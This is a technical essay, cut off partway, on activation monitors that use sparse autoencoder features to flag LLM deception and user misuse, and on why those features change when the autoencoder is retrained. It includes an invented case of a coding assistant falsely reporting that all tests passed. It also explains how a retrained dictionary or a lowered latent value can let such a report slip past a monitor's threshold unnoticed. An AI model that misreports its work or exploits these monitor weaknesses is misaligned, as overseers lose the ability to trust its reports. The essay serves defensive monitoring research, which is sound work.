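# Choosing stable internal features for deception and misuse monitors

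## What does an activation monitor read, and why would its features change?

Companies that run large language models want to know when a model deceives its users and when a user tries to do harm with it. They can have people or a second language model read the conversation, or they can use an activation monitor. An activation monitor is a classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text, and flags a given kind of text or behaviour.

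Some activation monitors first use a small network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to translate the model's activations into a long list of more readable features. Engineers retrain SAEs, and a retrained SAE produces a partly different list. A monitor whose rules refer to the old list may then fail, or keep running while it measures something else. Statisticians use a method called stability selection for a related problem, choosing variables without depending on the luck of one sample. It repeats the choice on many random subsamples and keeps only the variables that are chosen often. Whether it can also pick features that survive retraining depends on what exactly changes when an SAE is retrained.

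### Activations and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector, often several thousand numbers long. These vectors are the activations. A monitor usually reads a single layer. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes misuse monitors for Google's Gemini models that read one from the middle of the network. The model computes its activations anyway, so reading them takes far less computation than running a second model over the conversation.

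The simplest monitor is a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the vector by its own weight and adds up the results. It then averages these sums over the tokens and applies the logistic function to get a score between 0 and 1. Fitting the probe means finding weights that give high scores to labelled examples of the target behaviour and low scores to everything else. This raw-activation probe doesn't use an SAE, so retraining an SAE doesn't affect it. But a reviewer can tell little from its thousands of weights about what it responds to.

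### Sparse autoencoders

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, start from two hypotheses about why single activation numbers are so hard to read. One is that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, spread over many numbers. The other is that it packs in more concepts than the space has dimensions, by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. An SAE tries to recover those directions without any labels. It learns to rebuild each activation vector from a few entries in a long list, and two equations define it:

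Encode: z = σ(E x + b)

Decode: x̂ = D z + d

Here x is the activation vector of one token and x̂ is the rebuilt version. The vector z is much longer than x, and almost all of its entries are zero. Each entry belongs to one latent, the basic unit of the SAE. A row of the matrix E, with an offset from b, determines how strongly the latent fires, and a column of D holds its decoder direction. Together, the columns form the dictionary. The vector d is another offset. For Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents fired on a token, and the rebuilt vectors accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the originals, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

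Training minimises a loss with two parts:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(z)

The left term is the reconstruction error. S(z) penalizes using too many latents, and λ sets the tradeoff between accuracy and sparsity. The main SAE designs differ in the function σ and in the penalty.

The older design uses ReLU, which turns negative values into zero, with an L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of all the latents' activations. This is easy to train, but the penalty grows with the strength of each activation, so it pulls every activation towards zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied TopK to language models. TopK keeps the k largest values for each token and sets the rest to zero. Because k directly limits how many latents fire, the L1 penalty is no longer needed. However, whether a latent fires now depends on how strongly the others do.

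JumpReLU, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), gives each latent its own learned cut-off. Values below the cut-off become zero and values above it pass through unchanged. The penalty counts active latents. This count does not change smoothly as a cut-off moves, so training has to estimate the slope from values close to the cut-off. Unlike TopK, JumpReLU lets the number of active latents vary from token to token. *Gemma Scope* (2024), which describes a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, cites this as an advantage. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still used JumpReLU as the main choice for a new collection on Alibaba's Qwen3.

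### From a conversation to an alarm

In an invented example, a user asks a coding assistant to run the tests for a payroll program and report the result. The test run crashes halfway with a memory error, but the assistant replies that all 214 tests passed. A monitor like those in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) would process this conversation as follows.

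The monitor first encodes every token with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). If the SAE's dictionary has 65,536 latents, a 900-token conversation becomes 900 lists of 65,536 numbers, with perhaps sixty nonzero numbers in each list. Tillman and Mossing at OpenAI trained their SAE with TopK but switched to a JumpReLU cut-off for this step so that they could compute each latent independently.

Next the monitor pools the 900 lists into one. Max-pooling keeps, for each latent, the highest value it reached anywhere in the conversation. A latent that fires only on the sentence about the 214 tests therefore keeps its full value, whereas averaging over 900 tokens would reduce it to almost nothing. The monitor could also read only the last token. *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, a preliminary Anthropic report by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues on detecting bioweapons requests, found that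 whether max-pooling or the last token worked better depended on the test data.

The third step needs labelled examples. For each latent, the developer compares its average pooled value in deceptive conversations with its average in honest ones, then ranks the latents by the size of the difference. Tillman and Mossing kept about the top 1,000. A logistic regression fitted to those latents gives each one a weight. An L1 penalty on the weights sets many of them to exactly zero, so the regression narrows the choice further. (This penalty acts on the classifier and has nothing to do with the one inside the SAE.)

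Suppose three latents contribute most to the monitor's score in the payroll case. Latent 4,112 fires on reports of finished work, latent 20,871 on error messages and latent 51,903 on covering something up. Their pooled values are 2.1, 3.0 and 1.4, and their weights are 0.4, 0.5 and 1.5, so the weighted sum is 4.44. Adding the intercept of −4.0 gives 0.44, which the logistic function converts to a score of 0.61.

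The monitor raises an alarm if the score of 0.61 is above a threshold, which the developer sets on separate data. If the payroll monitor's threshold is 0.55, the conversation goes to a reviewer. Kramár and colleagues chose their threshold by minimising a weighted error in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as a missed attack. In *AgentDecept*, a benchmark of deception by AI agents, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead fixed the false-alarm rate in advance, at 1%, 2% or 5% of neutral turns.

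This approach is attractive because a reviewer can look up what each latent responds to. Bricken and colleagues built a very small classifier, a decision tree on three latents. One latent fired on mentions of dangerous pathogens, another on how to aerosolise something, and the third on how to keep a pathogen viable.

### Deception is harder to label than misuse

A misuse monitor looks for a user who seeks harmful help, such as instructions for breaking into a network. A deception monitor looks for a model that says something it represents as false, or that hides an aim. The payroll conversation concerns only the deception monitor, since the user asked for nothing harmful. Both monitors can use the same pipeline, but labels are much easier to get for misuse because a specialist can read a request and judge it. Kramár and colleagues had cybersecurity experts curate and label attack prompts,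 along with harmless lookalikes such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. They also added synthetic multi-turn conversations.

Text alone is not enough to label a statement as deceptive. The payroll assistant might have written the same sentence if it had misread the log. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a confident label requires claims about what a model believes and intends, and that researchers don't have enough examples where those claims are safe. Role-play is one obstacle, as in a widely used honesty test where the model plays a secret agent who must reassure the President about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro replied with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, which looks more like fiction writing than an attempt to fool anyone. Prompts can also change what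 a model believes. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, it stuck to that identity so firmly that calling its answers lies seemed wrong.

They also separate lying, which is asserting something the model believes to be false, from strategic deception, which is a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Lies are easier to collect, but labelling them still requires knowing what the model believes.

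Researchers therefore create many of their examples. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a typical method, pairing each of 306 true facts with two system prompts, one describing an honest assistant and the other a deceptive one. The model's reply states the fact but stops five words before the end, so it could still end truthfully or not, and the probe is trained on the activations of that unfinished reply. This produces clean pairs, but the deception is instructed, which is the kind that Smith and colleagues doubt.

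Zhang and colleagues compare an agent's report with the record of what it did, so they don't have to determine what the model believed. The payroll reply would count as deceptive under their rules, whatever the model represented internally. They ran nine models on 477 tasks designed to elicit deception, but only 424 of about 4,080 runs with a clear verdict were deceptive. Only two of those showed an agreed case of equivocation, meaning evasive wording about a known problem. They had another model write extra dialogues from 12 templates to train their probes. Developers have to choose a deception monitor's latents using small, partly artificial datasets like these.

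### Two sources of instability

The features in a monitor can change because the dictionary changes, or because the choice of latents within a fixed dictionary changes.

Retraining with a new random seed is the least obvious of several ways to get a new dictionary. SAE training starts from random weights, and its loss has many local optima, so different starting weights lead to different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) kept the model, data and data order the same, but only 30% of the latents in one large dictionary had a counterpart under another seed. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) attribute part of this difference to different seeds leading to different directions within the same region of activation space.

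Features can also change when developers train an SAE on new data, often with that aim. Bricken and colleagues gave their SAE extra biology text to get sharper biology latents. In an interim report, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, an SAE trained on web text failed to capture the direction linked to a small chat model's refusals, while one trained on chat data captured it much better. Developers also change the size of a dictionary, and a broad latent in a small dictionary may split into several narrower latents in a larger one.

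Updating the language model itself does not always require retraining the SAE. In *DLM-Scope* (2026), SAEs trained on a base model worked nearly as well on its instruction-tuned version as SAEs trained on that version, except at the deepest layer. The model was a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tests existing SAEs on models after some of their weights are removed. When half the weights were removed from a Gemma 3 model, the unexplained share of variance rose from 1.1% to 2.4% under one pruning method and to 7.7% under a cruder one. Under the cruder method, the average number of active latents per token also fell from 11.4 to 4.5. However, reconstruction quality is averaged over everything the model represents, so it can remain high even if the few latents behind a particular alarm fire less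 than before.

The choice of latents can change even without retraining. If two latents fire on nearly the same conversations, either would work for the classifier, and an L1 penalty tends to keep one and drop the other. Changing a few labelled examples can change which one it keeps. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) ranks latents by their median position across several fits because L1 coefficients are sensitive to how many latents enter the regression.

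Changes in the choice of latents and changes in the dictionary need different remedies. More labelled conversations should steady the choice of latents, but they won't steady the dictionary, because its training never used the labels. Freezing the dictionary stops it from changing but doesn't steady the choice of latents. Stability selection in its usual form resamples labelled data, so it addresses the choice of latents, and extending it to changes of dictionary requires a further argument.

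### What breaks in practice

The latent numbers are the first thing to change, because the order of latents in a dictionary is arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose point out that shuffling them doesn't change what the SAE computes. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) gives an example from physics. Across four separately trained dictionaries, one role belonged to latents 1006, 662, 918 and 808. Another belonged to latents 195, 539 and 706 in three of the dictionaries, and no latent filled it in the fourth. In the payroll monitor, the weight of 1.5 would now apply to whatever latent sits at position 51,903, perhaps one for recipes, and the software would give no error message.

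When the latent numbers change, the old labels no longer apply. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) propose sharing one dictionary among several models. They observe that under current practice, a new model needs a new SAE, new descriptions and new analyses. Matching old latents to new ones can save some of that work, but a match may be narrower than the original. For example, it may respond to covering up a crime but not to covering up a failed test.

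A threshold can fail even when a new latent matches the old one well. Suppose the counterpart of latent 51,903 has the same meaning but reaches only 0.9 in the payroll conversation, where the old latent reached 1.4. The score drops from 0.61 to 0.42, below the threshold of 0.55, and the false report passes without an alarm.

The audit notes record why someone trusted each latent, including which conversations they read and which false alarms they found and accepted. Those notes describe latents in the old dictionary, so a reviewer has to repeat the checks on the new latents before relying on them. A raw-activation probe may also need refitting and retesting when the model changes, but it has no latents to match or relabel.

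## How much do features change between training runs, and why?

To measure how many latents survive retraining, researchers need a rule for when latents in two dictionaries count as the same. A latent's index number is arbitrary, so they usually compare the latents' directions instead.

### Matching latents across dictionaries

Most studies compare two latents by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions, u and v:

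cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The cosine of the angle between two directions is 1 if they are identical, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The usual cut-off, c, is 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of about 46 degrees. Two random directions in a 768-dimensional space typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so a pair above 0.7 is very unlikely to be a coincidence.

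A researcher also has to choose how to pair latents from the two dictionaries. Nearest matching pairs each latent in dictionary A with the most similar latent in dictionary B, so several latents in A may share a match. One-to-one matching uses each latent in B at most once, with the Hungarian algorithm finding the pairing that has the highest total similarity.

Suppose latents A1 and A2 have cosines of 0.92 and 0.78 with B1, but only 0.30 and 0.25 with B2. Nearest matching pairs both with B1, and both pairs pass the cut-off. One-to-one matching can use B1 only once, so it pairs the latents to maximise the total cosine. The best pairing is A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 (1.17, against 1.08 the other way round), which leaves A2 without an acceptable match because its cosine with B2 is below the cut-off.

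In practice such conflicts are rare. Gerasimov and colleagues used nearest matching, and when they switched to the Hungarian algorithm, the two sets of matched latents overlapped by 97.8%. Nearest matching also takes much less computation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single one-to-one comparison took a few hours on a multi-core processor for dictionaries of 65,536 latents.

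It matters more whether the matching rule also uses encoder directions. Paulo and Belrose run the Hungarian algorithm once on encoder directions and once on decoder directions. They count a latent as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same latent and both cosines reach 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this strict share and two looser measures, the share of latents whose best decoder cosine exceeds 0.7 and the average of the best cosines. All three measure how well two dictionaries agree, but an average of 0.7 does not mean that 70% of latents have a match.

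The cut-off of 0.7 is a convention, but some evidence supports it. In one pair that Paulo and Belrose matched at 0.75, both latents responded to percent signs. In a pair at 0.44, one latent responded to abbreviations in legal citations and the other to punctuation. Song and colleagues had a language model describe each latent and then rate the similarity of each pair's descriptions from 1 to 10. Pairs with a cosine above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs between 0.34 and 0.58 averaged 4.1.

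The share of latents that count as matched can still depend heavily on the similarity cut-off. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared a dictionary trained on 5 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. For 67% of latents, the encoder and decoder matched the same latent in the other dictionary. Only 2% also had encoder and decoder cosine similarities above 0.7.

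A monitor reads how strongly a latent fires, and matching decoder directions do not guarantee matching activations. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) compared two TopK dictionaries for Pythia-160M, a small language model. After one-to-one matching, the dictionaries' decoder directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but both latents in a pair fired in only 40% of the cases where at least one did. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) reported a more encouraging result on the smaller Pythia-70m, where the activations of matched latents had a median correlation of 0.90. That figure covers only latents with a match above 0.7 in every other run, whereas Nelson and colleagues included poorly matched ones. A developer moving a monitor to a new dictionary should therefore check that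 the old and new latents fire on the same conversations, and not rely on cosines alone.

### How many latents reappear

Paulo and Belrose published the first large finding in January 2025. They used 8 billion tokens to train two TopK dictionaries, each with 32,768 latents and a different seed, on the output of one feedforward block of Pythia-160M. Under their strict rule, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their latents. The same test on a dictionary of 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B gave the 30% mentioned earlier.

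They then trained seven more dictionaries on Pythia-160M to see whether the missing latents would eventually appear. About 35% of a dictionary's latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share fell slowly as they added runs, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. Many unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but it had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with its assigned partner in the other dictionary, which had an unrelated meaning.

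With eight comparisons, though, one can say little about any single latent. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents and 64 active per token. They took one as the anchor and checked, for each of its latents, how many of the other 95 dictionaries contained a match. If latent i has a match in X of them, its estimated reappearance probability is

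p̂ = X / 95

Since the seeds are independent, X follows a binomial distribution with 95 trials, so the standard error of p̂ is at most about 0.05. With only eight comparisons, it could be as large as 0.18.

The average reappearance probability was about 0.75, but the distribution had two peaks, with many latents reappearing almost every time and a smaller group almost never. Gerasimov and colleagues call a latent stable if p̂ is at least 0.95, which here means a match in 91 or more of the 95 dictionaries. They call it unstable if p̂ is at most 0.05, or four matches or fewer. The shares depended on the type of SAE:

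| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance explained | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 85.6% | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 2.8% | 71.6% |
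| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 3.8% | 60.2% |

(BatchTopK applies the limit on active latents across a batch of tokens instead of to each token. HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels.)

The types that explain more variance tend to be less stable, but JumpReLU with 93 active latents explains as much variance as TopK with 80, and only a third as many of its latents are unstable. The old ReLU design is the most stable by far, but it needs 91 active latents to explain slightly less variance than TopK does with 32. Small differences in the table deserve little weight, because Gerasimov and colleagues also report different figures (8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable) for what seems to be the same TopK configuration with 64 active latents.

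Many latents lie between the two peaks. In the TopK row with 64 active latents, 38% are neither stable nor unstable. The selection threshold matters most for these latents, since one that reappears 70% of the time passes a lenient threshold but fails a strict one.

Song and colleagues reached a different conclusion about which SAE type is most consistent. They compared seven types on Pythia-160M by average cosine similarity after one-to-one matching, and TopK and BatchTopK scored highest, at about 0.80. The measure may explain part of the disagreement, because their ReLU dictionaries contained many rarely active latents that matched badly and lowered the average. They also tuned each type for the highest consistency. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, discuss the conflict and mention Paulo and Belrose's suggestion that different numbers of dead latents (ones that never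 fire) explain some of it. For now, developers can't choose a stable SAE type from the literature and have to measure stability on their own model.

The rates also vary a lot between models and layers. With the same TopK settings, the unstable share in GPT-2 was 21.9% at layer 4 and 3.1% at layer 10. At layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, it was 0.5%. In Pythia-160M, when the dictionary grew from 32,768 to 65,536 latents, the unstable share rose from 9.6% to 46.8% at layer 7 but fell at layer 4.

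### Why the two sets of rates differ

The 42% and 75% figures measure a similar quantity, because the average reappearance probability is also the average share of latents that have a match in one other run. But the experiments differ in almost every other way, so the gap doesn't show that later dictionaries were better. Paulo and Belrose required both the encoder and the decoder to agree, while Gerasimov and colleagues looked only at the decoder. Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries also had twice as many latents, came from a different model and read the output of a feedforward block. The GPT-2 dictionaries read the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output.

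Gerasimov and colleagues also tested a version of Pythia-160M with dictionaries of 32,768 latents, a setup closer to the earlier experiment. In that test, 57% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, already more than the 42% that Paulo and Belrose found in a single pair. Differences in model and dictionary size therefore cannot explain the whole gap. The encoder requirement is a likely reason, though the two groups also used different training text. One-to-one matching is an unlikely reason, because Paulo and Belrose got nearly the same share when they used nearest matching instead.

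The figures of 35% and 8 to 10% are even harder to compare, because 35% is the share of latents with no match in eight other runs, while 8 to 10% is the share with at most four matches in 95. A latent with a 10% chance of reappearing in any given run would have no match in eight runs 43% of the time, but would rarely have four or fewer matches in 95.

Another experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues supports using reappearance to test whether a latent reflects anything in the model. When they trained the same kind of dictionaries on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing, the share of stable latents fell sharply. Automatic descriptions of the latents could still score well, so a high-scoring description is not enough to show that a latent is more than an accident of training.

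### Why different runs find different directions

A strictly convex loss has a single lowest point, which training can reach from any start. The SAE loss isn't convex, because training adjusts the encoder and decoder together and the best choice for each depends on the other. This produces local optima, points where no small change improves the loss. Some differ only in the order of their latents, but others contain different latents. Paulo and Belrose give this as the mathematical reason for their result and add that TopK may make it worse. A tiny change in an activation can move a latent in or out of the top k, which makes the output jump. They say they would have expected different optima to overlap more. How much runs differ depends on the activations and the size of the dictionary.

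Correlated directions are one source of instability. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) traces the problem to the matrix of dot products between the active latents' directions. For two directions of length 1 with cosine ρ, the matrix has eigenvalues 1 + ρ and 1 − ρ. If ρ is 0.9, the smaller eigenvalue is 0.1, so the reconstruction barely changes when one latent fires more and the other less. For example, if the first latent fires at strength 1 and the second is silent, swapping them changes the list of activations by 1.41 but the reconstructed vector by only 0.45. The reconstruction error therefore only weakly determines how activation is split between the two latents. In a synthetic test with correlations of about this size, over 95% of the latents in TopK dictionaries died at typical sparsity levels.

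Dictionary size also affects how much features change between runs. Song and colleagues created data from a known list of true features, so they could check which ones each dictionary recovered. When the dictionary had 160 latents for 80 true features, the learned directions matched the true ones well, with an average cosine of 0.95. But two runs matched each other at only 0.77, because several latents could represent the same feature and the runs differed in which ones they learned. When the dictionary had 80 latents for 800 true features, the match to the true features fell to 0.75 and the match between runs to 0.60. A dictionary for a real language model is probably too large for some common concepts and too small for the many rare ones. On Pythia-160M, the average cosine between matched latents rose from 0.51 for the rarest group to 0.96 for the most frequent.

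### Several valid axes for the same region

A third cause is that a group of features may occupy a space with only a few dimensions, where many sets of directions work equally well. For example, in a plane, a dictionary whose two latents point along the horizontal and vertical axes reconstructs the point (1, 3) with activations of 1 and 3. Rotating both directions anticlockwise by 60 degrees gives a new pair that reconstructs the same point exactly, with activations of about 3.10 and 0.63.

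The new pair of directions spans the same plane as the old pair, but only one of the old directions has a match at a cut-off of 0.7. The old horizontal direction has cosines of 0.50 and −0.87 with the new pair, so it has no match. The old vertical direction has a cosine of 0.87 with one of them, so it counts as matched even though the new latent isn't quite the same.

Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on synthetic data with 100 true features in 32 dimensions. Eighty of the features pointed in generic directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Each data point was the sum of eight features chosen at random. They trained TopK dictionaries on these points from several seeds. The 80 generic features reappeared almost every time and closely matched the true directions. The 20 features in the plane reappeared with an average probability of only about 0.25, but the subspaces the dictionaries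 learned for them were more alike than expected by chance.

They then looked for the same pattern in the real GPT-2 dictionaries. They applied a singular value decomposition, which finds the r axes that best summarise a set of vectors, to the decoder directions of all unstable latents from one run. Those axes captured nearly as much of the unstable directions from another run as of the directions from the original run. So although individual latents did not reappear, the unstable latents in each run occupied much the same part of activation space.

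This suggests that a monitor might read a whole region and ignore the choice of axes within it, but the region is large. The unstable latents occupied about 59% to 65% of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, or about 450 to 500, as measured by effective rank, and the stable latents occupied about 80%. A monitor that reads 450 dimensions at once is close to a raw-activation probe and gives a reviewer little to interpret. To be useful, the region would have to divide into small parts that each represent one concept, and the measurement does not show that it does. Gerasimov and colleagues also caution that other mechanisms may produce some of the unstable latents.

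### When two runs would have to agree

A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it uniquely, apart from trivial changes such as reordering the latents. If SAEs were identifiable in practice, a developer could train until two runs produced matching dictionaries, then ignore the choice of random seed.

Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that gives conditions under which two dictionaries must be the same up to the order and scale of their latents. At most k latents can be active on each input, both dictionaries must reconstruct the data perfectly, and no two different lists of latent activations with at most k active can produce the same output (the spark condition). The theorem also requires enough suitable data.

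Real dictionaries don't meet these conditions. They leave some variance unexplained, and they are trained on far fewer examples than the theorem's sufficient number, which is k times the square of the number of ways to choose k latents. For 16,384 latents with 64 active, that number has more than 360 digits. Checking the spark condition directly is also impractical because the computation is NP-hard (*Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency*, 2025). Other recovery proofs assume a particular kind of data. One, described in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026), requires features that are extremely sparse and have no positive dot products with one another.

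Even a perfectly stable dictionary might not guarantee stable activations. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents on some inputs. They also prove that the dictionary and the activations are both nearly unique if reconstruction error is low, latents that occur together have nearly perpendicular directions, and the combinations of active latents are varied enough.

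Nelson and colleagues tried to build SAEs that come closer to these conditions. On synthetic data, the active latents of two runs overlapped by 99.7% when the SAE had a more powerful encoder. On Pythia-160M, the same version reconstructed activations better than a standard TopK SAE, but its overlap was slightly lower (37.5% against 39.8%). A simpler change was to let latents take negative values, so that one latent could cover a direction and its opposite. This raised the overlap to 63.1% but made reconstruction slightly worse. They think the remaining problem lies in training rather than in what the encoder can express.

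### More data helps, up to a point

Longer training makes dictionaries more alike. Ghosh and colleagues trained dictionaries on 1% to 10% of the activations from a 500-million-token run on Gemma 2 2B and compared each with the dictionary from the full run. For one type of dictionary, the share of latents that passed the strict matching rule rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was close to its final quality even at the smaller budgets. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* reports an extreme case in which training reused a limited store of activations. Reconstruction seemed to have converged, but the decoder similarity between seeds was within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give. A developer who stops training when the reconstruction error flattens may therefore stop much too early for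 a monitor that depends on individual latents.

But more data does not remove the problem. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased the training length from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the unstable share of features fell at first and then settled near 8%, while the stable share kept growing more and more slowly. Ghosh and colleagues prove that a run on part of the data and a run on all of it converge to the same features as the data grow, but the proof has to assume that the features are identifiable and that training finds the best solution. More data makes the measured loss a more accurate estimate of the true loss, which doesn't help if several dictionaries minimise it equally well.

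### Predicting stability from a single run

Training dozens of dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so Lim and colleagues asked whether one run could help predict which latents will reappear in others. They trained three TopK dictionaries on Pythia-70m and labelled a latent stable if it had a match in both other runs and unstable if it had a match in neither. Then they tried to predict the label from six statistics of a single dictionary.

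The best single predictor of stability was neighbour crowding, the average cosine between a latent's decoder direction and its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Its AUROC was 0.816. AUROC is the chance that a random stable latent gets a higher score than a random unstable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. How often a latent fires had an AUROC of only 0.610. Combining all six statistics gave 0.869.

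Latents in crowded regions reappeared more often than isolated ones, which surprised Lim and colleagues. They had expected every run to find an isolated latent, and a crowded region to leave room for different choices. The evidence suggests that the matches are the same features, rather than different ones that fall within 46 degrees of each other because the region is crowded. The activations of matched latents agreed best in the most crowded regions, and the second-best match hardly ever fired on the same tokens. The researchers also rotated one dictionary at random, which keeps its internal crowding but destroys any real correspondence, and crowding then predicted nothing. They suggest that crowded regions may hold important concepts that every run has to represent.

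This may be compatible with the idea that correlated directions cause instability, though the two seem to conflict. Near-duplicate directions were rare in these dictionaries, and a crowded latent can still be far from parallel to its neighbours. No experiment has settled whether the two conflict.

A predictor trained on Pythia-70m also worked on the larger Pythia-410m, with an AUROC of 0.819, close to the 0.831 of a predictor trained on that model's own labels. On GPT-2, it reached 0.772 when the researchers rescaled the statistics for that model, but only 0.414, worse than guessing, when they didn't. A developer could use such a predictor to discard the least promising latents before training extra runs. It is less suited to making the final choice, because Lim and colleagues left out the hard cases, which are latents that matched in one run but not the other.

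### Runs that only look stable

All these measurements assume that the runs start from different weights. If two runs start from the same decoder, their latents may match at the end only because they matched at the beginning. Brzozowski and Chung distinguish stability (agreement at the end of training) from stabilisation (runs with different starts moving towards each other). Only stabilisation is evidence that the data determine which latents a run learns.

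Their main example is the archetypal SAE, which Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025 as a more stable design. Each decoder direction is a weighted average of representative data points, which the training method finds by clustering. The clustering gives the same points every time, so two runs begin with identical decoders. Fel and colleagues found that the finished dictionaries were more alike than those of ordinary SAEs.

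Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia-160M from random starting weights and measured the average distance between two runs as 1 minus the best cosine similarity. After 50 million tokens, the distance had fallen from about 0.88 to 0.35. It fell to 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs with random starts. They also gave an ordinary TopK SAE the clustered starting points. In a separate comparison that used one-to-one matching, its final distance was 0.112, compared with 0.170 for the archetypal SAE and 0.200 for a TopK SAE with a random start. In these tests, the shared start produced the apparent stability, and the archetypal constraint slowed convergence. The experiments covered one language model layer and one class of images, so the constraint might still help elsewhere.

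Cosine similarity can also make features look more alike than they are. Activations in a language model often have a large average component, and directions that all contain it look alike even if they differ in everything else. In the data that Brzozowski and Chung used, the cluster centres had an average pairwise cosine of 0.362, which fell to 0.002 after the researchers subtracted the mean activation.

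Public SAE collections can have the same problem. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that it had initialised every SAE in Gemma Scope with the same random seed. Paulo and Belrose think an earlier study's success in matching latents between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2 probably depended on that shared seed. Anyone who uses such a collection to test whether a monitor's latents persist could overestimate how well they do.

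Shared starting weights may also have affected the data experiments by Ghosh and colleagues. In two of the three matched pairs they print as examples, the latent has the same number in both dictionaries (2,782 in one pair and 1,507 in the other). With independent starts, the chance of a matched pair sharing a number would be less than 1 in 16,000. If the runs did share their starting weights, the 29% match at 50 million tokens is probably higher than independent starts would give.

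A simple check is to measure the distance between runs at both the start and end of training. A developer may have good reason to start a new dictionary from the old one, since this could keep more latents in place. But the survival of those latents would then be little evidence that an independent run would find them.

Retraining in practice changes more than the starting weights. Paulo and Belrose, Song and colleagues, Gerasimov and colleagues, and Lim and colleagues all used the same data in the same order for every run. Lim and colleagues think this probably made their dictionaries easier to match. A company that retrains an SAE usually has new data, and perhaps a new version of the language model, so it should expect fewer of its monitor's latents to reappear than these rates suggest.

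## How does stability selection work, and what does its error bound promise?

Stability selection closely resembles counting how often a latent reappears in retrained dictionaries, but statisticians designed it for repeated selection on a single dataset. That dataset had far more variables than samples, and small changes in the data changed which variables were selected. Statisticians proved a limit on the number of wrong selections in that setting, and this limit is the main reason to borrow the method.

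### Voting over random half-samples

Stability selection repeats an ordinary selection method, called the base selector. A common choice is the lasso, which is linear regression with an L1 penalty of strength λ. A large λ sets almost every coefficient to zero, and more variables enter the model as λ falls. Choosing λ is the hard part. Analysts often use cross-validation, which fits the model on part of the data and keeps the λ whose model best predicts the rest. But that model tends to include many irrelevant variables.

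Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2009) introduced the method in *Stability Selection* and showed this problem in data on a bacterium that makes riboflavin (vitamin B2). The data covered 115 samples, each with a production rate and the activity of 4,088 genes. They kept six genes intact, chosen at random from the 200 most strongly associated with production, and made the other 4,082 irrelevant by shuffling their values across samples. They applied the same reordering to every shuffled gene, which kept the correlations among those genes but broke any link with riboflavin. The lasso with a cross-validated λ still selected 14 shuffled genes. Tuning λ by hand would not have solved this, because any λ low enough to admit all six intact genes also admitted many shuffled ones.

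Their method has five steps:

1. Draw half of the samples at random, without replacement.
2. Run the base selector on that half and record which variables it picks.
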